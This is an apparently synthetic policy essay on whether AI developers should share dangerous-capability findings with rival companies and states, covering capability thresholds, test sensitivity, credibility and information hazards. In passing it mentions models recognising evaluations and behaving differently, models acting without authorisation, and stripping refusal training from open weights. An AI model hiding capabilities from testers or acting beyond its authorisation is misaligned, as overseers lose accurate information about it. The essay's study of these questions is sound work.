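# Sharing dangerous-capability findings with rival AI developers

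## What a dangerous-capability finding is, and who the rivals are

The companies that build the most capable AI models test them for abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer systems. A dangerous-capability finding is a conclusion by a developer or an outside tester that a model has, or may have, such an ability. Several developers have published safety frameworks that set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the company promises stronger safeguards. The frameworks cover at length what a company should do to its own model after it crosses a threshold, but only briefly whom the company should tell. Google, for instance, aims to inform governments if a model poses a serious risk that its safeguards do not cover. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has one sentence about telling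 other organisations, which the company "may also consider".

A developer whose test results exceed the danger threshold must decide right away whether to keep them inside the company, tell its government, warn competitors in private, or publish.

On the night of 6 August 2026, staff at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, concluded from a few days of tests and expert opinions that they could not rule out that an unreleased model called Astra had reached the framework's Critical level for cyberattack. The company announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The announcement listed OpenAI's first steps, including a pause on internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, and gave transparency toward the public and the safety and security communities as the reason for publishing. It did not discuss what competitors,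 who could also read it, might do with the news.

### How a developer arrives at a finding

A finding depends on the threshold, and some thresholds are more exact than others. OpenAI rates a model Critical for cyber if, without human help, it can produce working "zero-day exploits of all severity levels" against many well-defended, real-world critical systems. A zero-day exploit is a working attack through a software flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal. Google defines its cyber threshold by consequences. A model reaches it by helping enough with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale".

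Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, sets two capability thresholds for biology in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). A model crosses the lower one if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain, and then use, chemical or biological weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. It crosses the higher one if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that now limits the development of new weapons that could do as much harm as Covid-19 or more.

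Google and Anthropic both try to measure uplift, which is how much better a person performs a harmful task with the model than with other available resources, but they use different baselines. Google compares with a world without generative AI, while Anthropic, for its higher biological threshold, suggests comparing with a world that has only the best models of 2023. The sentence "our model has crossed the biological threshold" therefore means different things depending on which company sends it, and a rival that receives it without further detail cannot easily translate it into its own framework.

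OpenAI tested Astra with automated benchmarks and expert-led attacks. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) reports a score of 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build exploits from known flaws. OpenAI doubted this score because some of the problems might have leaked into the training data, so it built a new version from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did far better on these than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and discovered and used two zero-days in the process. In the expert-led attacks, Astra escaped the protective sandbox of a hardened browser as soon as the browser opened a file, and went from an ordinary user account on a hardened operating system to full control of the machine.

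Test results depend on how hard the testers work to draw out a model's abilities. This work, called elicitation, covers prompts, tools, extra computing time and sometimes extra training. Google tries to test a model with the kind of supporting software that outsiders would later build around it, but warns that they may put much more effort into eliciting an ability than the company puts into assessing it. In the published history of its policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that some of its 2024 tests left out basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason in steps or taking the best of several attempts, although it thought it probably had not seriously underestimated the model's abilities.

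Safeguards can also mask an ability, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have answered. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, therefore tested several variants of a later OpenAI model, including one with neither trained refusals on biology nor external filters. The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) puts SecureBio's access at 26 October and its final report at 13 November, and 18 days is a short time for a search whose result depends on effort.

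The last step is judging what the evidence amounts to. People had to do this twice in Astra's case, which went from "cannot rule out" on 7 August to a firm belief on 1 September that the model met the threshold. Sometimes the decision is about how to treat a model rather than what it can do. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card*, from July 2025, said the company had "decided to treat" that product as High, the level below Critical, in biology and chemistry. Google concedes that its assessments often involve "some level of subjective analysis". On a different threshold, the automation of AI research, Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that ruling out a crossing required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Because findings depend on judgement, a rival that receives one has to decide how far to trust the people who reached it.

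These decisions delay a company's work and use up its computing. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company will not deploy a model rated High until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk, and a Critical rating applies the same requirement to development. Eleven days after the Astra announcement, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that a significant number of the model's workloads were still on hold, and that the new monitoring used roughly a fifth as much computing as the workloads it covered. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that, as the release approached, OpenAI planned to give the strongest cyber functions to only a small group of testers. The rating soon became less unusual. Both models that OpenAI launched on 17 November carry it, along with a High rating for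 biology and chemistry, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

### Why a test gives a lower bound

A model that does something in a test can do it, but a model that fails may still have an ability the testers missed. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) presents a small theoretical model of this asymmetry that is still useful for understanding why findings tend to come late.

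Suppose that a single scale, $y$, measures how severe a danger is, and that tests sit along it from mild to severe. At time $t$ the AI system's true level is $y_t$. Every test for something above $y_t$ fails, because the system cannot do it. Tests below $y_t$ detect the ability only at some rate $r(y)$, the test sensitivity, which is high where testers have many good tests and low where they have neglected the ground. The testers' estimate, $\hat{y}$, is the most severe level at which any test succeeded. It can fall short of the truth and can never exceed it. The chance that testers notice that the system has passed a threshold $y^*$ is then

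$$P(\hat{y} \ge y^*) = 1 - \exp\left(-\int_{y^*}^{y_t} r(u)\,du\right)$$

The integral adds up test sensitivity between the threshold and the system's true level of danger. The chance of detection is therefore zero when the system crosses the threshold, and rises only as the system moves further past it. If the sensitivity is 1 per unit of danger everywhere, testers have a 50% chance of noticing the crossing when the system is about 0.7 units past the threshold, and a 95% chance at 3 units. Doubling the sensitivity halves both distances.

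When a developer announces that its model has crossed a dangerous-capability threshold, the model probably crossed it some time earlier, and it can do at least what the tests showed. A competitor that has found nothing may have a model with the same ability but weaker tests. Bova and colleagues name competition between leading laboratories as one cause of weak testing. Competition can keep companies from developing good tests or from acting on the results.

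The estimate is guaranteed never to be too high only if no test succeeds for the wrong reason. A model that saw a benchmark's answers in training can break that condition, which is why OpenAI rebuilt ExploitBench. The estimate can also be too low. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, "may be more prevalent than we believe", and a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. The single scale is also crude, since a system could know a lot about virology and still be poor at planning laboratory work. For these reasons I would put little weight on the exact curve, but I would still take seriously that detection comes late.

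### The parts of a finding

A dangerous-capability finding has seven parts, and the developer can share or withhold each one. OpenAI's three posts about Astra between 7 August and 1 September 2026 show how unevenly a company may treat these parts.

| Part | What it contains | What OpenAI published about Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Bare fact | That a model crossed a threshold, or may have | Stated on 7 August, confirmed on 1 September |
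| Degree | How far past the threshold the model is, and how reliably it performs | Some scores, and outlines of successful attacks |
| Threat model | Who could do harm, by which steps, and where the model would help them | Two routes in outline: malicious users, and the model acting without authorisation |
| Test items | The questions, tasks and targets | Names and short descriptions of tests |
| Elicitation method | The prompts, tools, computing time and extra training that drew the ability out | Little beyond the level of access at which the tests ran |
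| Training recipe | The data, methods and computing that gave the model the ability | Mentions of reinforcement learning, but no recipe |
| Safeguards that worked | The measures that contained the model or blocked misuse, and what they cost | The most detail: isolation, monitoring, refusal rates |

The threat model is probably the least familiar of these. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI companies, advises developers to write out scenarios that specify the attacker, the weaknesses and techniques involved, the stages of the attack and the likely damage. Developers can then see at which stage an AI's help would matter most.

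Published documents already separate several parts of a finding. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document for the November models, has separate chapters for capabilities, threat modelling and safeguards. Anthropic redacts its published risk reports to protect, among other things, details of its training methods. Developers can also describe tests without publishing them. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account of one evaluation in which the model had to modify, in simulation, the DNA of three harmless stand-in organisms. A reader can learn from this account what kind of task it was, but could not rerun it.

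The separation is not perfect, though. Even a general description of a test hints at which step the testers consider the bottleneck, which is part of the threat model. A precise account of the safeguards may also suggest what the model did that made them necessary.

### Who the rivals are

The obvious rival is a domestic competitor, as Google and Anthropic are to OpenAI. After learning of a finding, it can run similar tests on its own models, copy a safeguard or hold back a release, but it can also assign researchers to match the capability. It answers to the same authorities as the company that shared the finding, and those authorities can intervene. In June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to take two models offline until the end of the month. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026), a national security commentary, starts from that episode.

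Under Google's and Anthropic's current frameworks, information about a rival's model can also affect how strict each company is with its own. When Google decides whether a release is acceptable, it considers what other public models can do. If one of them is similarly capable and has few safeguards, Google judges the added risk of its own release to be probably low. Anthropic fears that if it paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections" would set the pace, so it commits to its most demanding recommendations only where it can be confident that the other relevant developers are following them too.

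A foreign company has much the same technical options as a domestic one, but under different constraints. The sender's government cannot inspect the company or order a model offline in the same way. The company may have no comparable threshold, and its own government may ask to see whatever it learns. Google points out that releasing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, may allow others to remove its safeguards. If a foreign company matched the capability and then published the weights, no one could recall them. A domestic company could do the same, but the sender's government would have more ways to prevent it.

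A foreign state may want the dangerous capability for itself. Google notes that models able to greatly assist cyberattacks might interest well-resourced states. A state could direct its own developers to build such a model or try to steal the existing one, and a public finding identifies the company whose servers hold it. For its higher biological threshold, Anthropic therefore recommends security strong enough that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to cause catastrophic harm with stolen weights. But a state can also use a warning in ways no company can, by repairing government networks, preparing hospitals or raising the matter in diplomatic talks.

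It is unclear how a developer would deliver such a warning discreetly. Hersman writes that the United States has no established mechanisms for sharing information about biological risks, even between government and industry, and a developer trying to alert a foreign government would presumably find it harder still. A public post avoids this problem by giving competitors, foreign companies and foreign governments the same text at once. The alternative is tiered disclosure, in which different recipients get different amounts of detail.

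An information hazard is a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. A dangerous-capability finding can be an information hazard even without technical detail, because the idea alone may create risk (an idea hazard) or because sharing it draws attention to something people could already have known (an attention hazard). A rival that learns of a finding may test its own models sooner, guard them better or delay them. It also learns that someone has built the capability, and may conclude that it is worth having.

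## What a warning can do for a rival

Warning value is the harm that a recipient avoids by testing, safeguarding, delaying or preparing after being told of a finding. Testing comes first, since a developer that has not found an ability in its own model has little reason to guard against it. In the model by Bova and colleagues, the chance of noticing that an AI model has crossed a capability threshold depends on how sensitive the tests are beyond that threshold. If a rival's model is one unit past the threshold and its tests there have a sensitivity of only 0.5 per unit, the chance that its testers have noticed is 39%. If a warning leads them to build tests four times as sensitive, the chance rises to 86%.

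*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), a proposal for a US reporting system that drew on interviews with 66 experts, lists ways recipients of a warning could respond. A government could order tests of other models trained at a similar scale. A developer could limit who uses its model and for what, pause it until countermeasures exist, or protect its weights better against theft. Security matters even if a rival doesn't plan to release its model, because a thief would get the dangerous capability whether or not the rival had tested for it. If the sender also shares the safeguards that worked, the rival doesn't have to develop its own. *On closed-door AI safety research*, an essay on why companies keep such work private, gives as one drawback of secrecy that a company may release a model that a competitor's unpublished methods would have made safer.

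Each month that a rival waits also gives defenders time to prepare, for example by repairing software flaws or improving the screening of DNA synthesis orders. The UK's AI Security Institute measured how long defenders have before open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, catch up with closed ones. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. But *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* points out that defenders gain time only if attackers do not yet know that the ability is available, or know but cannot get a system that has it. A public announcement tells attackers that the ability is available, so defenders then depend on every company with such a model restricting access to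 it.

A finding can also give rivals something to agree on. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, describes "if-then commitments", in which a developer promises a specific action, such as pausing training or improving security, if its systems reach a certain level of capability. People can agree to the same commitment even if one expects that level next year and another thinks it is decades away. A shared finding is then evidence that the condition has been met.

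Between states, sharing a finding may also signal a wish to cooperate and avoid a race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) uses the precedent of permissive action links, devices that guard against the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, which the United States shared with the Soviet Union. The precedent fits only part of a finding, though, because permissive action links made Soviet weapons harder to misuse without making them more powerful. Evidence that a model can build exploits could also help a rival develop that capability.

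Before Xi Jinping's visit to America in September 2026, hopes for a new consensus between the two countries centred on the risks of terrorists making bioweapons, hackers crippling infrastructure and AI models going rogue, according to *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026). The two governments had not held official AI talks since 2024.

### The premises

For a warning to reduce harm by changing what a rival developer does, five things have to be true:

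1. The rival's model is near the threshold, or past it.
2. The rival does not know this.
3. The rival believes the warning.
4. The rival is able to act on it.
5. The rival is willing to act on it.

If each of the five premises had an independent 80% probability, all five would hold about a third of the time. That may be enough to justify a warning when the possible harm is catastrophic, and one message can reach several rivals. But the premises are not independent. A rival closer to the threshold is more likely to have noticed already, so evidence for the first premise is evidence against the second.

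A sender usually cannot tell how close a rival is to a dangerous capability, because it knows only the models that the rival has released. Outside tests of those models can help. In July 2026 AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench. K3 did not manage to run code of its own choosing on the target in any of the 41 tasks, while the most capable models did so in 20 on average.

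General progress is another clue, since a rival that has caught up in coding is probably not far behind in hacking. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, describes how K3's successor got steadily better at exploiting software flaws as Moonshot scaled up the later stages of training. Moonshot traced the ability to security material in the general data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning mix, but according to Maier, nobody had set out to teach the model to hack.

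The main objection to the second premise is that a competent company near the threshold will find out for itself, as Moonshot did in the same episode. But finding out a month after releasing the weights is too late, and testers may not think to look for an unintended ability. The strength of the premise depends on how much a rival would learn without a warning, and how soon.

### Why a rival might not believe it

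A company that calls its model dangerous also advertises the model's power, and it gains if competitors slow down in response. *On closed-door AI safety research* notes that a reputation as "the only safe lab" also brings commercial rewards. A recipient has more reason for suspicion when the sender has publicly attacked its way of doing business. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reported that Dean Ball, who heads strategic futures at OpenAI, warned in July 2026 that the dominance of open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism". If OpenAI had written to Moonshot that month urging it to keep K3's weights private, Moonshot's managers would have had good reason to treat the letter as a competitor's move. Governments are no more trusting. On AI safety, China and the United States "each see the other as the problem", according to the headline of PBS News' *A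 global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026).

An honest sender can also lose credibility by warning early. OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, and became confident of one more than three weeks later. If the later evidence had pointed the other way, recipients would have taken the next announcement less seriously.

The best remedy is evidence that the recipient can check without trusting the sender. ExploitBench, developed by Carnegie Mellon University, is public, so a rival can run it on its own model and computers, and the result doesn't depend on the sender's motives. But a low score may reflect weak elicitation rather than a lack of capability, and senders are most reluctant to share their elicitation methods. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) treats some research on assessing dangerous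 capabilities as an area of mutual interest, but warns that methods for drawing out more dangerous capabilities could be sensitive to share.

A neutral tester can partly solve this by running the sensitive tests and reporting only the result. AISI and CAISI have no stake in whether OpenAI beats Anthropic, but they belong to two allied governments, so a Chinese company could doubt their neutrality. Their record helps somewhat. Their report on K3 placed the Chinese model well below the American frontier in hacking, which they would be unlikely to publish if they wanted to frighten people away from Chinese models. Testers that sometimes report reassuring results deserve more trust when they report alarming ones.

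The sender can also do something that would be too expensive if it were bluffing. Suppose that it gains $B$ if its rivals slow down. A costly step separates honest senders from bluffers only if

$$c_{\text{honest}} < B < c_{\text{bluff}}$$

where each $c$ is the net cost of the step to that type of sender. Pausing one's own model can meet this condition. An honest sender believes the model is dangerous, so the pause also protects it from an accident or a theft, and this lowers the net cost. A bluffer loses the working time and gets no protection in return. OpenAI's hold on many Astra workloads was a step of this kind, as was the extra computing it spent on monitoring. But rivals had only OpenAI's word for both, and the company launched two models with the same rating in November. A pause that outsiders can check would be more convincing.

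*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* suggests that governments should credibly signal that they do not intend to turn the capability into a weapon. It cites the annual reports that members of the Biological Weapons Convention are supposed to exchange.

### Whether a rival can act, and wants to

Some rivals may believe a warning but have no good way to act on it. A company that hosts its own model can monitor users, block requests and ban accounts. These measures stop working once others run the model on their own machines, and AISI found that people with the weights can often easily reverse the training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. The testers repeated their request when DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused a hacking task.

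Filtering the training data lasts longer, but Moonshot's results with it were modest. The company removed security-related data from two stages of K3.1 Pro's training but kept general coding tasks. On its internal test of building working exploits for recently disclosed flaws, a version trained without the filtering solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81.0%. Still, a company that can't make its model safe can delay its release, which requires no special technique.

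Willingness is the weakest premise. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formal reason for doubt, in a model of a winner-takes-all race to artificial general intelligence. It concerns "warning shots", meaning limited disasters, which ought to move people more than a test result does. A simplified version of the reasoning goes as follows. The winner gets a prize $V$ and the loser gets $S$, which is close to zero. Disaster costs both of them $D$ and happens with probability $p$, whoever wins. The advantage of winning is

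$$(V - pD) - (S - pD) = V - S$$

and $D$ has dropped out. A warning that raises a company's estimate of $D$ makes the race look worse without making it any less worth winning. If the company also thinks that its own AI would be safer than its rival's, the advantage becomes $V - S + (p_{\text{rival}} - p_{\text{self}})D$, which grows with $D$. The warning then speeds the race up.

The cancellation works only if the disaster hurts both sides equally. That is plausible for a loss of control over a very powerful AI, but less so for a cyberattack or an outbreak that investigators trace to one company's model, because courts, customers and regulators would then punish that company. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* makes an exception for warnings severe enough to bring in outside liability.

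Moonshot's conduct suggests that some rivals will hold back a little. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reported on 24 October that the company had published a rule that its open weights should not "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". China had proposed export controls on AI tools for writing malware and finding vulnerabilities only a week earlier, so it is hard to tell how much Moonshot acted on its own initiative. It is also unclear how hard Beijing will push developers to hold back. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Xi's July 2026 speech called for both openness and "security and controllability", and judges that the government has not yet decided how to balance them.

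### Two weeks before a release, and two years behind

A warning matters most to a rival that is two weeks from publishing its weights. Published weights can't be recalled, so a timely warning could prevent permanent harm. Let $C$ be the loss from delay and $H$ the harm if the model really is dangerous. Delay is worthwhile for the world if the probability that the warning is correct exceeds $C/H$. If the harm is 50 times the loss, any probability above 2% is enough, so even a rather dubious warning is worth considering.

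The rival bears only a share $s$ of the harm, so its own threshold is $C/(sH)$. If $s$ is 1%, the threshold is 200%, and no evidence could persuade the company to delay out of self-interest. It would delay only if it cared about harm to others, or if a government raised its share of the harm through liability or ordered the delay.

Two weeks is also too short for some remedies, such as filtering the training data and training the model again. A company could keep the weights and go on selling access, and Moonshot already had such a service when it announced K3.1 Pro. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* offered the model in the company's own apps immediately and promised the weights by 4 November, 11 days later. But withholding weights can be expensive. Within three days of unveiling K3, Moonshot had stopped taking new subscribers because demand exceeded its computing capacity, and Krywko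 explains that open weights let a model spread on other companies' machines.

The closest thing to a real test came that same month, when AISI and CAISI published their assessment of K3 on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's promised deadline for releasing the weights. K3's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting offensive work. In one of ten attempts, it completed a simulated attack on a company network that the agencies estimate would take a human expert about 20 hours. Moonshot released the weights, as The Decoder reported in *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. This does not prove that warnings fail, because the assessment also placed K3 far below the frontier, which was a reason to go ahead.

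Moonshot's rule for K3.1 Pro creates another difficulty. According to Maier, the company justified the release by saying that the model was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. By this reasoning, each stronger hacking model that an American company releases raises the capability level at which Moonshot may publish weights. Google's framework, which takes into account what other public models can do, leaves room for a similar argument.

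A rival developer two years behind has no dangerous model to test, guard or delay, so the sender loses little by waiting until the rival is closer. A warning would also immediately encourage the rival to build the capability. A rival state is different, because attackers can already reach its hospitals and networks even if its developers are two years behind. Its defenders need the warning now, which is a reason to tell them what to repair and leave out how the model works.

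### Christiano's case for sharing

In 2023 the AI researcher Paul Christiano made the best-known argument that sharing information about capabilities reduces risk, even if it also attracts investment. He made it when ARC Evals, a testing group he had helped set up that later became METR, had to decide how much to publish about its tests of GPT-4 and Claude for dangerous abilities. Christiano favoured publishing the tasks, the results, accounts of where the systems did well or badly, and small improvements in how to build agents (systems that carry out tasks in many steps).

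Christiano's main reason for sharing was that underestimating AI capabilities is dangerous. Developers who underrate their systems take too few precautions, and governments respond to evidence of what AI can do. Even a careful developer can fail if it makes a wrong assumption, such as that its model cannot tell a test from real use. Christiano guessed that realistic gains in understanding could cut the risk by tens of percent. He also made what he called a wild guess that the benefits of sharing were five to ten times as large as the harm from faster progress.

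Christiano had several reasons to think that sharing would do little harm. More money could do little to speed up the people advancing AI. Published results mostly informed outsiders, since those who worked with the models already knew their abilities. And faster progress now would be partly offset by slower progress later, because developers would have used up the easy improvements. Suppose that sharing speeds AI up by one day, that a fraction $r$ of the day comes back later, and that a day of preparation is worth $m$ times as much then as now. The net gain is $rm - 1$ days. Christiano put $r$ at about 0.5 for work on agents and $m$ at 2 or more. With $r = 0.5$, the net gain is zero at $m = 2$ and one day at $m = 4$.

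Early readers of the essay raised several objections. One, who still thought sharing results was good on balance, doubted that agents would keep working in steps people could follow, as Christiano hoped, and expected developers to train them by trial and error on whole tasks. Training has since moved somewhat in that direction, and Moonshot AI credits the gains of K3.1 Pro to reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. Another said that demonstrating something in a controlled test is an improvement if others are about to try it anyway, but may be harmful otherwise. A third feared that companies would compete for the highest score on a danger test, and suggested publishing only the best result any model achieved on each task.

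ARC Evals wrote in *Managing risks of our own work* that its staff were, on average, sympathetic to Christiano's view, though less confident. Some reviewers of its draft had significant concerns about fuller publication, so it removed complete transcripts and the more detailed accounts of its agents' strengths and weaknesses. It also reported a case of the harm that critics feared. Auto-GPT's creator said that a description of the group's tests had inspired him to build the program, an early one that let GPT-4 pursue goals by itself. ARC Evals thought that something similar would soon have appeared anyway, since developers had built a comparable tool, LangChain, before it published its work.

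One part of the calculation is weaker now than in 2023, when the more valuable days of preparation were still ahead. Now that OpenAI has rated models Critical, a day of preparation today may be worth about as much as one next year, and with $m = 1$ and $r = 0.5$ each day of acceleration loses half a day of preparation. Christiano also wrote mainly about AI systems taking power from people. When the danger is that someone will misuse a model to attack others, publishing a finding also informs the attackers.

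His argument also applies less well to rivals than to the public. If people inside AI companies already know what the models can do, a warning will neither speed them up much nor protect them much. A warning helps a competitor most when it has underestimated its own model, but that competitor would also learn the most from it about what it could build.

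## How disclosure shows that a capability is achievable and worth pursuing

How much a rival learns from a warning depends partly on the form the information takes. The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished six forms in *Information Hazards* (2011), and five of them matter here.

A data hazard comes from spreading specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. The AI equivalent would be the code of a browser exploit that a model wrote, or the prompts and tools that led the model to write it.

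An idea hazard is a general idea that can create risk even without detailed instructions. Bostrom's examples are using nuclear fission to make a bomb and growing bacteria along a gradient of antibiotic so that they evolve resistance. Such an idea may be enough guidance for a developer with the right skills. A comparable idea in AI would be that a general coding model, trained further by reinforcement learning, can find and exploit unknown flaws in a hardened browser. Bostrom adds that merely demonstrating that something is possible can make it more likely that someone will replicate it.

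An attention hazard arises when someone points out a few effective ways to do harm, which an adversary would otherwise have to find among countless possibilities. Many public benchmarks already measure what AI models can do, but if a developer announces that its new model improved sharply only in exploiting browsers, rivals and attackers know where to look first. Secrecy can also draw attention to an idea. According to The New York Review of Books, a Soviet physicist inferred that America had a secret nuclear project because its journals had stopped printing new papers on the subject. Even condemning a weapon can attract interest in it, and *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) cites two weapons programmes that such statements helped to inspire.

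A template hazard arises when others imitate an example, sometimes without noticing. OpenAI launched two models rated Critical within eleven weeks of confirming that rating for Astra. Another company could see this as the normal way to handle such a model and copy the release without the safeguards.

A signalling hazard arises from what a message reveals about its sender. Competitors could infer from OpenAI's 7 August announcement that the company had a much stronger hacking model than any it had released. They could also infer that it had just stopped part of its work on that model, which gave them an opportunity to catch up.

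### Four things a rival can learn

A rival deciding whether to build a capability can learn from a disclosure that it can be done, that it is worth doing, how to do it, and how to measure progress towards it. Each of these comes from a different part of a dangerous-capability finding.

Telling a rival that a model crossed a threshold is enough to show that the capability is achievable, provided that the rival believes it. A developer therefore cannot easily convince a rival that its model is dangerous without also convincing it that the capability is achievable. Results on a public test, or an expensive pause in the developer's own work, make both claims more credible.

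Whether the capability is worth having depends on how far the model exceeds the threshold and who could use it. A company with no interest in attacking anyone might still want a model that finds software flaws, because customers will pay to have their own flaws found. A state might want the same model for attacks.

A rival can learn how to achieve the capability from the training recipe and the elicitation method. Lewis and colleagues point out that harmful projects often need several pieces of information, and that the most hazardous piece is the hardest to discover. That piece may be a widely useful technique or unwritten practical know-how rather than an experimental result. By this reasoning, a developer should withhold whatever took its staff longest to work out, even if it sounds less alarming than the test results.

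A rival can use a good test of a dangerous ability to measure its progress and to decide early which experiments to abandon. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, compared four areas of safety research in which states such as America and China might work together. They judged cooperation to be harder on evaluations and shared infrastructure than on shared protocols or methods for verifying claims. Verification mostly confirms what a party already says about its system, whereas an evaluation uncovers things that nobody knew. They also distinguish two harms that joint safety work can cause. It can advance what the best AI systems anywhere can do, or it can help a rival gain on the leader. Giving a test to a company two years behind would mainly help that company catch up.

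### An illustrative investment decision

In a hypothetical example, a rival is considering a project to build a capability that would cost 10 and yield 25 if it succeeded. The rival estimates a 30% chance of success, so the expected return is 7.5, which is less than the cost, and it decides against the project. Then a competitor discloses that it has built the capability. The rival raises its estimate to 90%, which brings the expected return to 22.5, and it goes ahead.

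If the prize is 60, the rival's expected return was already 18 before the disclosure, so it would have entered anyway.

In general, a rival enters when the odds $p$ multiplied by the prize $V$ exceed the cost $c$. A disclosure that raises the odds from $p_0$ to $p_1$ therefore changes the decision only if

$$\frac{c}{p_1} < V < \frac{c}{p_0}$$

With these numbers, disclosure changes the rival's decision only if the prize is between about 11 and 33. Below that range, the project is not worth attempting even with a 90% chance of success, and above it, the rival would attempt the project without the disclosure.

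Any one of the four lessons can change the decision on its own, as the table shows for a prize that starts at 25.

| What the rival learns | What changes | Expected return | Expected cost | Does it enter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 7.5 | 10 | No |
| It can be done | Odds rise from 30% to 90% | 22.5 | 10 | Yes |
| It is worth doing | Prize rises from 25 to 40 | 12 | 10 | Yes |
| How to do it | Cost falls from 10 to 6 | 7.5 | 6 | Yes |
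| How to measure progress | It spends 3, runs a test, and spends the other 7 only if the test predicts success | 7.5 | 5.1 | Yes |

The last row assumes a perfect test. The rival always pays the first 3 but pays the remaining 7 only in the 30% of cases where the project will work, so it pays 5.1 on average. Its odds of success have not changed, but it enters because a failed project now costs it 3 instead of 10.

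The lessons also strengthen one another. Learning that the prize is 40 instead of 25 adds 4.5 to a rival's expected return if it thinks it has a 30% chance of success, and 13.5 if it thinks the chance is 90%. A sender that has already published that the capability is achievable should therefore be more careful about what else it says.

The example leaves out several things that matter in practice. A competitor's success is weaker evidence for a rival with a tenth of the computing power, whose odds might rise only to 35%, short of the 40% it needs. A disclosure can also lower the prize a rival expects, because it reveals that someone else got there first. If coming second is worth only 10, odds of 90% give an expected return of 9, and the rival stays out. A rival that was going to enter anyway may still move staff and computers onto the project sooner after a disclosure.

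### The atomic and hydrogen bombs

The most famous proof of feasibility is the atomic bomb that the United States dropped on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945. Stalin had restarted Soviet nuclear research in September 1942 to see whether an atomic bomb was feasible. According to an article in Physics Today, Soviet intelligence then gave Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, a clear grasp of American progress. But Stalin made the project a high-priority industrial effort only after Hiroshima, setting up a Special Committee on 20 August. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years and six weeks after the first American test.

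Publishers Weekly's review of David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* attributes the Soviet crash programme to what Stalin learned from Hiroshima about the bomb's strategic importance. The main lesson was probably that a bomb was worth building, since Kurchatov already had good evidence that one was possible. Stalin may also have had doubts that only an explosion could settle. The timing of the programme doesn't show how much each lesson mattered, because he learned both at once and spies were also supplying technical information.

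In 1952 an official American panel argued for delaying the first full-scale test of a hydrogen bomb, due that autumn, partly because the test would prove that the weapon was feasible. A hydrogen bomb gets much of its energy from fusing light atomic nuclei and can be a thousand times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The State Department had appointed the panel to advise on arms control, and its members included Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) recounts that the panel believed neither the United States nor the Soviet Union could develop the weapon without testing, and that before the first test there might still be a chance of an agreement to ban it.

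The panel expected a successful test to make the Soviets work harder, because they would need to match it and because it would prove such a device could work. It also worried that the radioactive debris would carry clues to the design. Paul Nitze, the State Department's head of policy planning, disagreed. He thought the Soviets would use a ban to catch up and then break it, and that an American lead might frighten them into accepting disarmament. The panel found no support in Washington, and the test, called Mike, went ahead on 1 November 1952.

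The Soviet Union tested a device that combined fission and fusion nine months later, in August 1953, and its first true hydrogen bomb in November 1955. This is only weak evidence for the panel's prediction, because nine months is very little time to start and finish such a project. According to an essay in The New York Review of Books, there is no sign that Stalin's government hesitated over thermonuclear weapons. Soviet scientists knew that such weapons were possible from their own work, from the spy Klaus Fuchs and from occasional public statements by Americans. The debris probably did not help them either, since their equipment was not good enough to analyse it properly. The panel was right about what a test can reveal, but the Soviets seem to have had little left to learn from this one.

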